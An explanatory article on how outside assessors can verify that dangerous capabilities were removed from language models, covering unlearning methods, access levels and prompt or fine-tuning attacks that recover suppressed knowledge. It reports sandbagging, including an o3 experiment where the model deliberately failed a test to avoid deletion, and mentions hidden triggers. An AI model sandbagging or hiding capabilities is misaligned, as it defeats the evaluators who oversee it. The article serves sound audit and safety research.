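# Model access levels required to verify capability removal

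## How capabilities are suppressed, and what access to a model means

Capability removal is the attempt to make an AI model unable to do something it could otherwise do. In large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the targets are usually dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody grow a pathogen or break into a computer network. A developer (the company that trained the model) may announce that it has removed such a capability. How well an assessor (any outside person or body) can check that claim depends largely on the access the developer allows. An assessor who can retrain the model or read the numbers inside it gets different evidence from one who can only send it questions and read the replies.

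The word "removed" can mean either suppression or removal proper. A suppressed capability does not appear in ordinary use, but somebody who tries can bring it back. A capability is properly removed when it is no easier to bring out of the model than out of a reference model, which is a comparable model that never learned it.

Suppose a developer trained a model on a fictional chemistry manual that describes a compound called tervane, which turns violet in salt water. The developer now says the model has forgotten the manual. Researchers use similar invented material. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests its method on TOFU, a set of synthetic biographies of 200 fictitious authors, where the task is to make a model that learned all 200 forget some of them. The model cannot have learned invented facts anywhere else, so it is simple to produce a reference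 model by training the same model without the manual. Real chemistry and biology are spread across many documents, so such a clean comparison is usually unavailable.

### One question on its way through a model

An assessor types, "What colour does tervane turn in salt water?" Software cuts the text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare word such as "tervane" probably becomes two or three tokens. The model also writes in tokens, one at a time, and bases each on all the text so far, including the tokens it has already written.

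The **weights** are the numbers that training sets, often many billions of them, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Whatever the model learned from the manual is stored in the weights, but an assessor who opened the file would find no entry reading "tervane: violet". A fact may not even have a particular place there. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making models forget, describes an experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of the weights worked as well as changing the regions that supposedly held the knowledge.

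**Activations** are the numbers that the model computes for this question. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines the incoming numbers with its own weights and passes on the result. At the last layer, the activations condense everything that came before into what *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) calls a prefix representation. The paper points out that a model can reproduce a memorised passage only if this representation carries information about the tokens that follow. So for the model to answer "violet", the activations must contain something that points to violet by the last layer.

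The final step turns the representation into **logits**, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose "violet" scores 9, "green" 6 and "blue" 5, with every other token far lower. Raising *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their sum, gives probabilities of roughly 94, 5 and 2 per cent. The logarithms of these probabilities are the log-probabilities. Somebody who sees only the reply sees one word, but the logits also show which word came second and by how much. This matters a good deal if the reply is "green" and "violet" scored only slightly lower.

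During training, the computer calculates a loss, a single number for how badly the model's predictions fit a piece of text. It then calculates the **gradient**, which describes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. **Fine-tuning** is more training of this kind on a smaller body of text after the main training has ended. Fine-tuning on a few dozen sentences about tervane would raise the probability of "violet", and the same method can also lower it.

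A model can predict a token correctly without having memorised the text. Shkabrii and colleagues give a small example from TOFU, in which an answer states that an author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The original model predicts all nine tokens in their simplified version of the answer. After their own unlearning method, it predicts six and misses "florist", "game" and "developer". A score of 6/9 can overstate how much the model remembers, because words such as "was" and "a" are common enough to guess. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore subtract the score expected from guessing.

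### Why a model may fail to answer

Suppose the assessor asks about tervane and the model does not answer "violet". This could happen for several different reasons, and in some of these cases the model has lost nothing.

The developer may have left the model unchanged and put a **filter** around it. An input filter blocks questions about the manual, and an output filter checks the draft reply and replaces it if it contains the manual. Other software acts while the model is writing. If it forbids the token "violet", the next most likely token, "green", is used instead. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classifies all of these as inference-time interventions. Because they leave the weights unchanged, it treats them as external filters and not as removal of anything the model learned. Anyone who obtains the weights without the filter can therefore still get the manual from the model.

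In **refusal training**, the developer changes the weights by fine-tuning the model to reply "I can't help with that", or "I don't know", to a class of questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the main safeguard against misuse, and as one that adversarial prompts can get around. The benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. The multiple-choice format is useful here because a model can decline an open question and still pick the right option from a list. The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4 per cent on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, but accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent, where blind guessing gives 25.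 The paper's interpretation is that the method mostly taught the model to refuse and left the facts in place.

**Unlearning** is further training, or direct editing of the weights, meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. Two methods that appear very often in this literature act on different parts of the model.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) acts on the probabilities of answers. It grew out of a cruder method called gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the text to be forgotten, so that the loss on the manual goes up. Gradient ascent keeps pushing after the fact has gone. Zhang and colleagues found that it soon wrecks the model, which loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, and they called this catastrophic collapse. NPO adds a brake. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives to the manual's answer, divided by the probability that the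 original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

over the text to be forgotten, where β is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start *r* is 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. As *r* shrinks, the push fades. With β set to 1, it follows from the formula that the push is at about 18 per cent of gradient ascent's strength once "violet" is a tenth as probable as before, and at about 2 per cent once it is a hundredth as probable. Developers commonly add a further term that rewards normal performance on other text. Nothing in the NPO formula refers to the activations, so the training has done its job once "violet" has become improbable, whatever the layers underneath still carry.

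Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) goes for the activations directly. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws the contrast in these terms: NPO operates in output space, RMU on hidden representations. The developer picks a layer and a random direction *u*, and fine-tunes a few consecutive layers to minimise

‖*h*(forget text) − *c*·*u*‖² + α × ‖*h*(other text) − *h*₀(other text)‖²

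where *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, *h*₀ is the same activation in the original model, and *c* and α are settings. The first part drags the activations for the manual's sentences towards one meaningless point. The second holds the activations for everything else where they were. Shkabrii and colleagues explain the effect with their florist and game developer. If the activations for both parents end up at the same point, later layers cannot tell the two apart, and the model has to give both the same occupation or none. In the manual's case, tervane and some other compound that turns orange would get the same colour.

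Researchers dispute whether NPO or RMU removes anything, and they classify the methods differently. Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention, placing NPO under removal and RMU under suppression. Yoon and colleagues place NPO under suppression of output likelihood and methods like RMU under obfuscation. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where the result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without the specified data, a test that neither method passes in general. A method's intended purpose is also weak evidence of its effect. Ren and colleagues concede that no theory guarantees removal by gradient ascent or related methods, including NPO. They cite an attack in which a model treated with gradient ascent fails on a full question but answers correctly when given only part of it, and other work in which a little further fine-tuning restores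 the knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for this. How much of a fact appears in the output depends on the decoder, which turns representations into words, while how much remains in the hidden representations depends on the backbone beneath it. A method can make the decoder insensitive to the fact and leave the backbone largely unchanged. The argument seems to apply most strongly to methods that work on output probabilities. It applies less to RMU, which disturbs the representations themselves, although the layers below the ones it retrains keep their old weights.

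A model may also have a **hidden trigger**. Someone with influence over its training can make it give the manual's answer only when the prompt contains a particular string of characters. To an assessor who doesn't have the string, the model will appear to have forgotten the answer. A model is **sandbagging** when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for example when the prompt looks like an examination. In both cases the knowledge is intact, and further ordinary questions are unlikely to expose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, therefore reserves the investigation of sandbagging for audits with some access to the model's internals.

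Finally, the developer may have **filtered the training data** to remove the manual, which leaves the model with no knowledge of it to suppress. Li and colleagues warn that users may put hazardous knowledge back through fine-tuning. Filtering also doesn't guarantee a score of zero. A model with no knowledge of tervane will still choose "violet" from four colours about a quarter of the time, and may do better if the name or the question offers a hint. Yoon and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks that treat lower scores as better. A model retrained without the data may still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses everything scores lower even though it resembles the retrained model less.

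| Explanation | What the developer changed | Is the fact still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Software around the model | Yes |
| Refusal training | Weights, so that the model declines | Probably |
| NPO | Weights, so that the known answer becomes improbable | Disputed |
| RMU | Weights of some layers, so that activations on the topic lose their meaning | Disputed |
| Hidden trigger or sandbagging | Possibly nothing on purpose; the behaviour varies with the prompt | Yes |
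| Filtered training data | The training text | No, unless the model can work the fact out |

The reply "I don't know of a compound called tervane" can have several causes. A filter can insert that exact sentence, and refusal training can teach it. A model may produce it after NPO or RMU because the old answer has become improbable or its representation of the topic has become noise. A model with a hidden trigger will produce it whenever the trigger is missing, and a sandbagging model may produce it under test. The reply would be true if the model never saw the manual. The wrong answer "green" is hardly more informative. Besides the routes already described, it could come from methods listed by Ren and colleagues that train the model on plausible false answers so that it resembles a model unfamiliar with the material.

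Rewording the question or offering options will sometimes reveal a crude filter or a refusal habit, but the space of possible prompts is far too large to search. More fundamentally, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who can only send queries cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. It adds that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's behaviour on just those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

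### The vocabulary of access

The usual terms for an assessor's access to a model come from the same paper by Casper and colleagues. They borrowed "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing, and added "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" access.

- **Black-box access** lets the assessor design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. The assessor can ask about tervane in a thousand ways.
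- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. The assessor might see that "violet" came a close second.
- **White-box access** is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning.
- **De facto white-box access** lets the assessor run any process on the model indirectly, but not copy the weights.
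- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system: training data, code, documentation, results of internal tests. Records of this kind could show whether the manual was ever in the training data.

In their comparison of techniques, test questions and manual attacks need only black-box access, while attacks guided by token probabilities need grey-box access. Attacks that use gradients, study of the model's internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning all need one of the two forms of white-box access. In the comparison, these forms differ only in whether the assessor can copy the weights. An assessor checking a removal claim could therefore, in principle, run every technical test on the list while the weights stay with the developer. Outside-the-box access is a separate dimension, and more of it does not make up for a lack of access to the model.

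*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) breaks black-, grey- and white-box access down into specific operations. It treats information about the model and time for testing separately, then combines them with model access into three levels tied to the European Union's code of practice. Its list for the model itself is as follows.

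| Depth | Operations in the list of Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Querying the model before release; sampling from checkpoints (versions saved during training); using a helpful-only model (a version without refusal training); reading the model's raw reasoning text; switching safety classifiers on and off |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the assessor's own data; changing how the system selects tokens; reading log-probabilities and logits; observing input embeddings (the numbers that first represent each token) and activations; seeing how the safety filters respond |
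| White-box | Viewing and changing activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a loss function of the assessor's choosing; inspecting and testing the safety classifiers directly |

The black-box row includes tests that a member of the public, who also has black-box access through a chat window, can't run. If "violet" appears as soon as the developer switches the classifiers off, the filter was suppressing it. If it appears in the helpful-only model, refusal training was probably suppressing it. Testing a checkpoint from before the unlearning shows whether the model had the fact in the first place.

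Researchers classify fine-tuning under different levels of access. Casper and colleagues place it under white-box access, whether de facto or full. Charnock and colleagues cite them for their three levels, but put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and fine-tuning with a custom loss function under white-box access. Brundage and colleagues also cite Casper and colleagues, but their summary of access levels puts custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access, with training data and source code. A longer list in the same document puts fine-tuning under "system access", with querying and model internals.

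Each placement has some justification. Fine-tuning uses gradients to change the weights, which suggests white-box access. But a developer can offer a fine-tuning endpoint, where the assessor uploads examples and gets back a retrained model to query, without seeing any weights or gradients. That looks more like grey-box access. The endpoint is also an extra resource that the developer has to set up specially, which may be what Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

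Other kinds of access besides fine-tuning are also classified inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues treat access to helpful-only models as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues treat it as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues also count raw reasoning text as black-box, but Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training data under white-box access in its glossary, although Casper and colleagues created a separate category for it. Its lowest audit level combines "black-box" querying with access to logits, which the glossary classifies as grey-box.

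Counting a fine-tuning endpoint as grey-box access seems the most practical convention, since the weights stay on the developer's servers and the assessor sees only what the endpoint returns. White-box access can then mean full use of weights, activations and gradients, whether or not the assessor holds a copy. Under any convention, though, each colour covers too much to describe what an assessor did, so the assessor should name the operations. For the manual, the assessor might report sending 10,000 questions with the classifiers on and again with them off, reading the log-probabilities of the twenty most likely tokens at each step, fine-tuning the model on 500 examples through the developer's service, and having no access to activations or training records. "Grey-box access" would be a correct label for this work, but it would also fit an assessor who read some log-probabilities and never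 fine-tuned the model, and so could not find out whether a little training would bring "violet" back.

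## Stating the removal claim and choosing the access it needs

An assessor's first step is to find out what the developer means by "removed". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, and that safeguards would block high-risk requests. Nobody can test that claim as written, because it leaves open how much ability the training took away and whether the blocked requests would succeed with the safeguards off.

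A more specific statement, such as "We didn't train it on this," can still mislead because it describes the training rather than the model. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but the model still improved substantially on them because it had become more capable in general. It came close to Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, at finding vulnerabilities, though it stayed far behind at exploiting them. The assessor therefore needs a statement about the model itself.

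### Four claims

An assessor can turn most removal statements into one of four claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. Withheld: the deployed product does not provide the capability.
2. Prompt-resistant: no prompt brings the capability out of the bare model, meaning the model with its filters off and without refusal training.
3. Training-resistant: training within a stated recovery budget does not bring the capability back. The budget is the data, training steps and computing that the test allows.
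4. Absent: the capability is removed in the proper sense, judged against a reference model.

A developer could make any of the first three claims truthfully about a capability that it has merely suppressed.

Claude Fable 5 is a clear case of withholding. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the product routes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos share the same underlying model. Anthropic could therefore say that Fable 5 withholds some of what Mythos can do, but a stronger claim, such as that those capabilities were removed, would presumably be false.

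To test whether a model is prompt-resistant, the assessor usually needs a helpful-only version that went through the same removal step as the model on sale, and should ask the developer to confirm that it did. A helpful-only version split off before the unlearning will still have the knowledge, so its answers won't show whether the model on sale has it.

A claim of training resistance is meaningless unless it states the attacker's budget, because enough training will teach almost any model almost anything. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a usable budget. Its simulated attacker has the unlearned weights, at most 400 samples of the text to be forgotten and at most 150 training steps, but no copy of the original model or any earlier checkpoint. A budget should also state whether the attacker may edit the model directly as well as train it, and how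 many attempts the attacker gets, because a second run with different settings may succeed where the first failed.

Training tokens are another measure of the budget. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared two ways of keeping medical knowledge out of a model with a billion weights. One filtered medical text out of the training data, and the other added gradient ascent on medical text during the original training to actively suppress the knowledge. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a database of medical papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. The actively suppressed model needed more than 20 times as many tokens as the filtered one.

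The filtered model in that experiment is close to what an assessor would use as a reference model, and it too eventually learned the material. The order of the four claims therefore holds only under certain conditions. Absence implies training resistance only for budgets too small to teach the reference model, and it implies prompt resistance only for prompts under which the reference model also fails. If an assessor pastes the page on tervane into the question, a model that never saw the manual will answer "violet". Opus 5 suggests a more worrying case, in which a model that never trained on a task does it through general ability. A claim of absence could then be true but offer little protection.

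Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, similarly define complete removal: restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. But this comparison is only as reliable as the test it uses. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned two small models on a set of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without some of them to produce reference models. A common test of forgetting measures how well a score separates the deleted documents from documents the model never saw, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. On one benchmark, the test gave 0.122 and 0.257 for the reference models, so it would have failed models whose fine-tuning had never included the deleted documents.

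The comparison documents seem to have been the problem, at least for the model that scored 0.257. They differed from the deleted documents in how likely the base model was to have seen them before fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder substituted better-matched documents, the score rose to 0.523. They recommend running the test on the reference model first and discarding the test unless the average falls between 0.45 and 0.55. Their reference models cover only what fine-tuning added, because nobody outside the developer knows what was in the original training data, so removal of a capability that came from that data is harder to assess.

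### Who could exploit a failure

The right claim depends on who might try to get the capability back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), states that an unlearning method is only as secure as the strongest class of attacker it has been tested against.

An ordinary user can only send text to the product, so it is enough for the product to withhold the capability, even from users who try to trick it. Prompt resistance is a second line of defence if the filters fail or the developer relaxes them on purpose. For example, Anthropic gives enterprises and researchers in its Cyber Verification Program a version of Opus 5 with fewer security restrictions.

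If a customer can use a fine-tuning service, the model has to be training-resistant against a training budget at least as large as the service allows. Access to fine-tuning varies by developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) recorded that Google offered fine-tuning of several Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI offered it for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Anthropic only for the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI has since been closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other services continue, including Amazon Bedrock, where AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's own Nova models for fine-tuning.

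A thief who copies the weights can edit them and can train them without the limits a service would set. The model then has to be training-resistant under a much larger budget that also covers edits, or the capability has to be absent. Even absence may not help if the developer keeps a copy from before the unlearning, because the thief might take that copy instead. *Dual-Space Smoothness* assumes the attacker has no such copy, which is reasonable for a customer but optimistic for someone inside the developer's network. An assessor concerned about theft should ask which earlier versions the developer has kept and how it protects them.

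Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do what the thief could, for as long as they like. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report on the main difficulty, which is that nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Any fixed budget will probably look small after a few years of cheaper computing. Of the four claims, only absence holds up here, because it means that the published weights give an attacker no more of a head start than a model that never had the capability.

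### Whether suppression is enough for a closed model

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers may reasonably ask why it should aim for more than suppression. Shah and colleagues give some support to this view, arguing that even partial progress that only makes a capability harder to restore reduces risk, particularly for closed models that users reach through an API (an interface for sending requests to the model). Someone who can only send text cannot run the training that would undo the suppression. The developer can also watch for suspicious requests and restrict risky capabilities to vetted users. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) similarly argues that attacks that retrain a model to recover knowledge are harder to mount through an API, especially if the provider limits fine-tuning or monitors queries.

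Shah and colleagues say complete removal has so far been technically elusive, and they warn that it may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Their plan combines suppression with monitoring, access restrictions and strong security for the weights.

The case against is that a closed model may not stay closed, most obviously because its weights could be stolen. Shah and colleagues themselves note that someone who has the weights can remove many safeguards by fine-tuning, and the cost can be low. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under 200 dollars of computing. That was refusal training, and unlearning may hold up better. But O'Brien and colleagues quote research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying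 capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little further training can restore the capabilities it hides. Unlearning by fine-tuning could easily have the same weakness.

The developer may also publish the weights later, after an assessor has approved a claim that was adequate only for a closed model. According to the Future of Life Institute's indicator, OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their frontier models private but released those of smaller models without safeguards designed to resist tampering.

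Fine-tuning services weaken the argument for suppression even while the weights stay private. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning API. A developer could respond by reapplying unlearning to every model its service returns. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning undoes an unlearning method, K-FADE, but that applying the method's weight changes again restores most of the effect. The developer must control the weights to do this, so it wouldn't help if they were stolen or published.

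Shankar and colleagues are much stricter than Shah and colleagues. They think suppressing outputs can be enough for copyrighted text, where the usual concern is that a user will get the model to reproduce a passage. For hazardous knowledge, they require at least "true forgetting", meaning the model is equivalent to one trained without the material, and they find that no method in their survey reliably achieves it. Much of the disagreement is about attackers with full access to the weights, such as someone who has stolen them. Shankar and colleagues think unlearning must stop these attackers, whereas Shah and colleagues leave them mainly to the developer's security team.

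Suppression can be enough for a closed model with well-protected weights and no fine-tuning service, but only while those conditions last. A developer that relies on suppression should claim that the capability is withheld or that the model is prompt-resistant, and should state the conditions next to the claim. It should not describe the capability as "removed". The assessor cannot confirm the security of the weights by testing the model, so that needs separate evidence.

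### Which checks bear on which claims

The table gives the least access that each check requires. "All but withheld" means prompt-resistant, training-resistant and absent.

| Check | Minimum access | Claims it can refute | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with filters on | Black-box: an ordinary account | All four | Withheld |
| Prompting a helpful-only model with filters off | Black-box: the special version | All but withheld | Prompt-resistant |
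| Many-shot prompting (many sample answers in one prompt) | Black-box: the special version | All but withheld | Prompt-resistant |
| Translated prompts | Black-box: the special version | All but withheld | Prompt-resistant |
| Reading token probabilities | Grey-box: log-probabilities | All but withheld | Prompt-resistant, absent |
| Recovery by fine-tuning | Grey-box: a fine-tuning endpoint | Training-resistant, absent | Training-resistant, absent |
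| Activation probes (small classifiers that look for the knowledge in the activations) | Grey-box: reading activations | Absent | Absent |
| Edits to activations or weights | White-box | Absent; training-resistant if the budget allows edits | Absent; training-resistant if the budget allows edits |
| Quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) | White-box | Absent; training-resistant if the budget allows edits | Absent, weakly |
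| Random noise added to the weights | White-box | Absent; training-resistant if the budget allows edits | Absent, weakly |
| Comparison with an earlier checkpoint | Black-box: questions to both versions | All but withheld, if the earlier version has the capability and both perform alike | None, but it shows that there was something to remove |
| Review of training data | Outside-the-box: the data, or a way to search it | Absent, if the claim rests on filtered data | Absent |

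No check establishes absence by itself, so wherever "absent" appears in the table, the assessor also needs a reference model, or at least a good argument about how one would behave. For example, a probe may pick up a fact that the model inferred from the wording of the question, and only running the same probe on a reference model would expose the mistake of treating that fact as retained knowledge.

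Refuting a claim is much easier than supporting one. If one prompt gets the ordinary product to answer "violet" reliably enough to rule out a guess, all four claims about tervane fail. Ten thousand failed prompts on the same product support only the claim that it withholds the answer. It therefore makes sense to run the prompting checks first, since a success may make the more demanding checks unnecessary. However, if the product found the answer through web search, this refutes the claim that it withholds the answer, but the model itself may not contain it.

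The public cannot run some black-box checks, such as comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint. Gulati and Wunder treat access to two checkpoints as a separate level, between seeing the released model's outputs and seeing its weights and gradients, and note that a regulator might have this access.

### From claim to access request

Suppose the chemistry manual describes 500 compounds. The developer used unlearning and says, "Our model has forgotten the manual." The developer sells a chat product and a fine-tuning service, and has no plans to publish the weights.

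The choice of claim to test depends largely on the fine-tuning service. A prompt-resistant model might still reproduce the manual after a customer trains it, so the assessor needs to test for training resistance. Absence would be a stronger claim than these customers require. The assessor proposes this wording: "Fine-tuning on up to 2,000 examples about 400 of the compounds, for up to 500 steps and in up to 20 attempts, does not raise the model's accuracy on the other 100 compounds above that of a reference model with the same training." The 100 compounds, which include tervane, are left out of the training because training on them would teach the model the answers again. If "violet" returns after training on the others, the model must have kept something.

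Setting the budget takes judgement. Shah and colleagues suggest matching the effort of a motivated attacker, but concede that nobody yet knows how much effort is appropriate. Two thousand examples is five times the allowance in *Dual-Space Smoothness* and well within a serious customer's reach. The developer should agree to the figure before testing starts, so that neither side can adjust it to suit the result.

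| What the assessor asks for | What it is for | What to ask for if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the model on sale, with the service's data screening off | The recovery test | The developer's staff run the assessor's training files, and the assessor questions the resulting models |
| Fine-tuning of a reference model trained without the manual | Shows how much the same training teaches a model that starts from nothing | Two smaller models, trained with and without the manual, with the same unlearning applied to the first |
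| Questions to the checkpoint from just before the unlearning | Shows that the model knew the manual and that the questions can detect it | That checkpoint's full replies to the assessor's questions, collected by the developer |
| A helpful-only version that went through the same unlearning, with filters off | Separates refusal from loss of knowledge | Log-probabilities for multiple-choice answers from the model on sale |
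| A search of the training data for the 500 compounds | Finds other texts that the unlearning may have missed | A written list of the sources that mention them |

The request specifies that data screening should be off, because screening is a separate safeguard. If the service rejects the assessor's files, the assessor learns something about the service but has not tested the model. Charnock and colleagues describe training data disclosure ranging from a list of excluded topics and sources to controlled searches of the dataset, so the assessor can negotiate for a level in between. The assessor should also ask for at least four weeks, because Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests.

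The developer is most likely to resist the first item, which the test requires. The fallback preserves most of the evidence, but the assessor has to trust that the staff ran the training. As a precaution, the assessor can plant a harmless invented fact in each file, such as the melting point of a compound that appears nowhere else, and ask each returned model for it. A model that cannot give the melting point probably did not receive the training, so its failure on tervane should not count. A correct answer does not show that the staff trained the right model, so the assessor should also ask for a signed record of which version they used. If the developer refuses the fallback too, the assessor can still test whether the model is prompt-resistant, but the claim of training resistance must be dropped.

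## Checks that need only replies or token probabilities

The first checks are queries to the model. The meaning of a failed query depends on how much of the system around the model the developer has switched off.

### From the public product to the model's reasoning

An assessor with an ordinary account tests the model together with its refusal training, the filters and any other model that takes over when a filter fires. The results can be misleading, as they were for Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, when the filters handed a prompt to the weaker Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through the API, the user got a refusal unless they had chosen to fall back on Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI scored the product at 93.18 per cent on a set of graduate-level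 science questions when Opus 4.8 retried the refused ones, and at 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures, so neither figure measures what Fable 5 itself knows about science.

A failure on the public product therefore doesn't rule out any of the possible explanations. If the product succeeds by answering "violet", the assessor should still check which model wrote the reply, since the stand-in may be the one that learned the manual.

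Chat products usually choose tokens partly at random, so a model may reveal an answer in one reply but not in another. A pre-release interface without rate limits helps the assessor account for this by asking each question hundreds of times. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) took 200 replies to each question from small models that had learned TOFU's fictitious authors, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* replies would reveal the answer. For a model treated with NPO, the chance rose from 20.6 per cent for one reply to 74.5 per cent for 128.

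Most of the apparent leak was not memory, because a reference model that had never seen the authors in question also went from 16.9 to 62.2 per cent, through lucky guesses or perhaps errors by the automatic checker. One of the paper's own unlearning methods reached only 4.1 per cent after 128 replies, so far below the reference model that the unlearned model may have learned to avoid the correct answers. Extra replies added almost nothing when sampling had little randomness, so the assessor should ask to control the sampling settings as well as the number of queries.

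Switching the filters off rules them out as the cause of a failure. An assessor can confirm that they are off by including a harmless question that they normally block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards of Fable 5 lifted. An assessor with access to both models could measure the effect of those safeguards directly.

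Testers should also remove the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt.

Testing a helpful-only model rules out refusal training as the reason for a failure, as long as that model went through the same unlearning as the model on sale. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused, which left open whether it could have done the task. The helpful-only version tried, but remained well below the ability needed to run such a campaign by itself.

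If the helpful-only model also fails on tervane with the filters off, the unlearning may have hidden the fact, the model may be waiting for a trigger or sandbagging, or it may not know the fact. Visible reasoning, which some models write out before they answer, can expose sandbagging. Joe O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers in its reasoning and then deliberately failed the test.

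Visible reasoning can prove sandbagging, but reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence and cannot rule it out. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, O'Brien reports, the model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Often there is also little reasoning to read. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, got only summaries of reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2, and got reasoning from GPT models too rarely to draw firm conclusions.

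### Rewording the question

A model may fail a question in one wording and answer it correctly in another. Assessors can rephrase the question as a dialogue or a poem, remove its technical terms, translate it, put irrelevant text in front of it, or show the model a few solved examples first. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried all of these in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, across eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3). Their main test was the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 per cent.

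The original Zephyr-7B scored 66.5 per cent, but only about 30 per cent after unlearning with either RMU or ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). Most rewordings made little difference, and solved examples did not help. But when Jang and colleagues put filler text in one language before each question, the ELM model's score rose to 57.3 per cent. Filler in two other languages raised it to only about 39 per cent. The successful filler contained no biology, so the model must still have had most of the knowledge. The same filler also worked on ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3.

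Jang and colleagues also compared all eight methods on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column gives scores on a short test of general knowledge.

| Unlearning method | Biology, plain questions | Biology, with the filler that defeated ELM | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 |
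| PullBack & proJect | 32.3 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| Representation Rerouting | 32.4 | 32.3 | 58.5 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 27.1 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| Gradient Difference | 27.4 | 24.8 | 45.6 |
| Representation Noising | 25.3 | 24.7 | 37.2 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0 | 27.7 | 50.1 |

Seven methods were robust, and Jang and colleagues judge that three of them, RMU, PullBack & proJect and Representation Rerouting, also kept general abilities close to those of the original models. The other four lost some general ability, so part of their robustness may be damage, since a model that has become worse at everything will also answer fewer biology questions. The division between these groups is not very firm. The general test has 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about five points, and RMU scored only three points above its variant with adversarial training.

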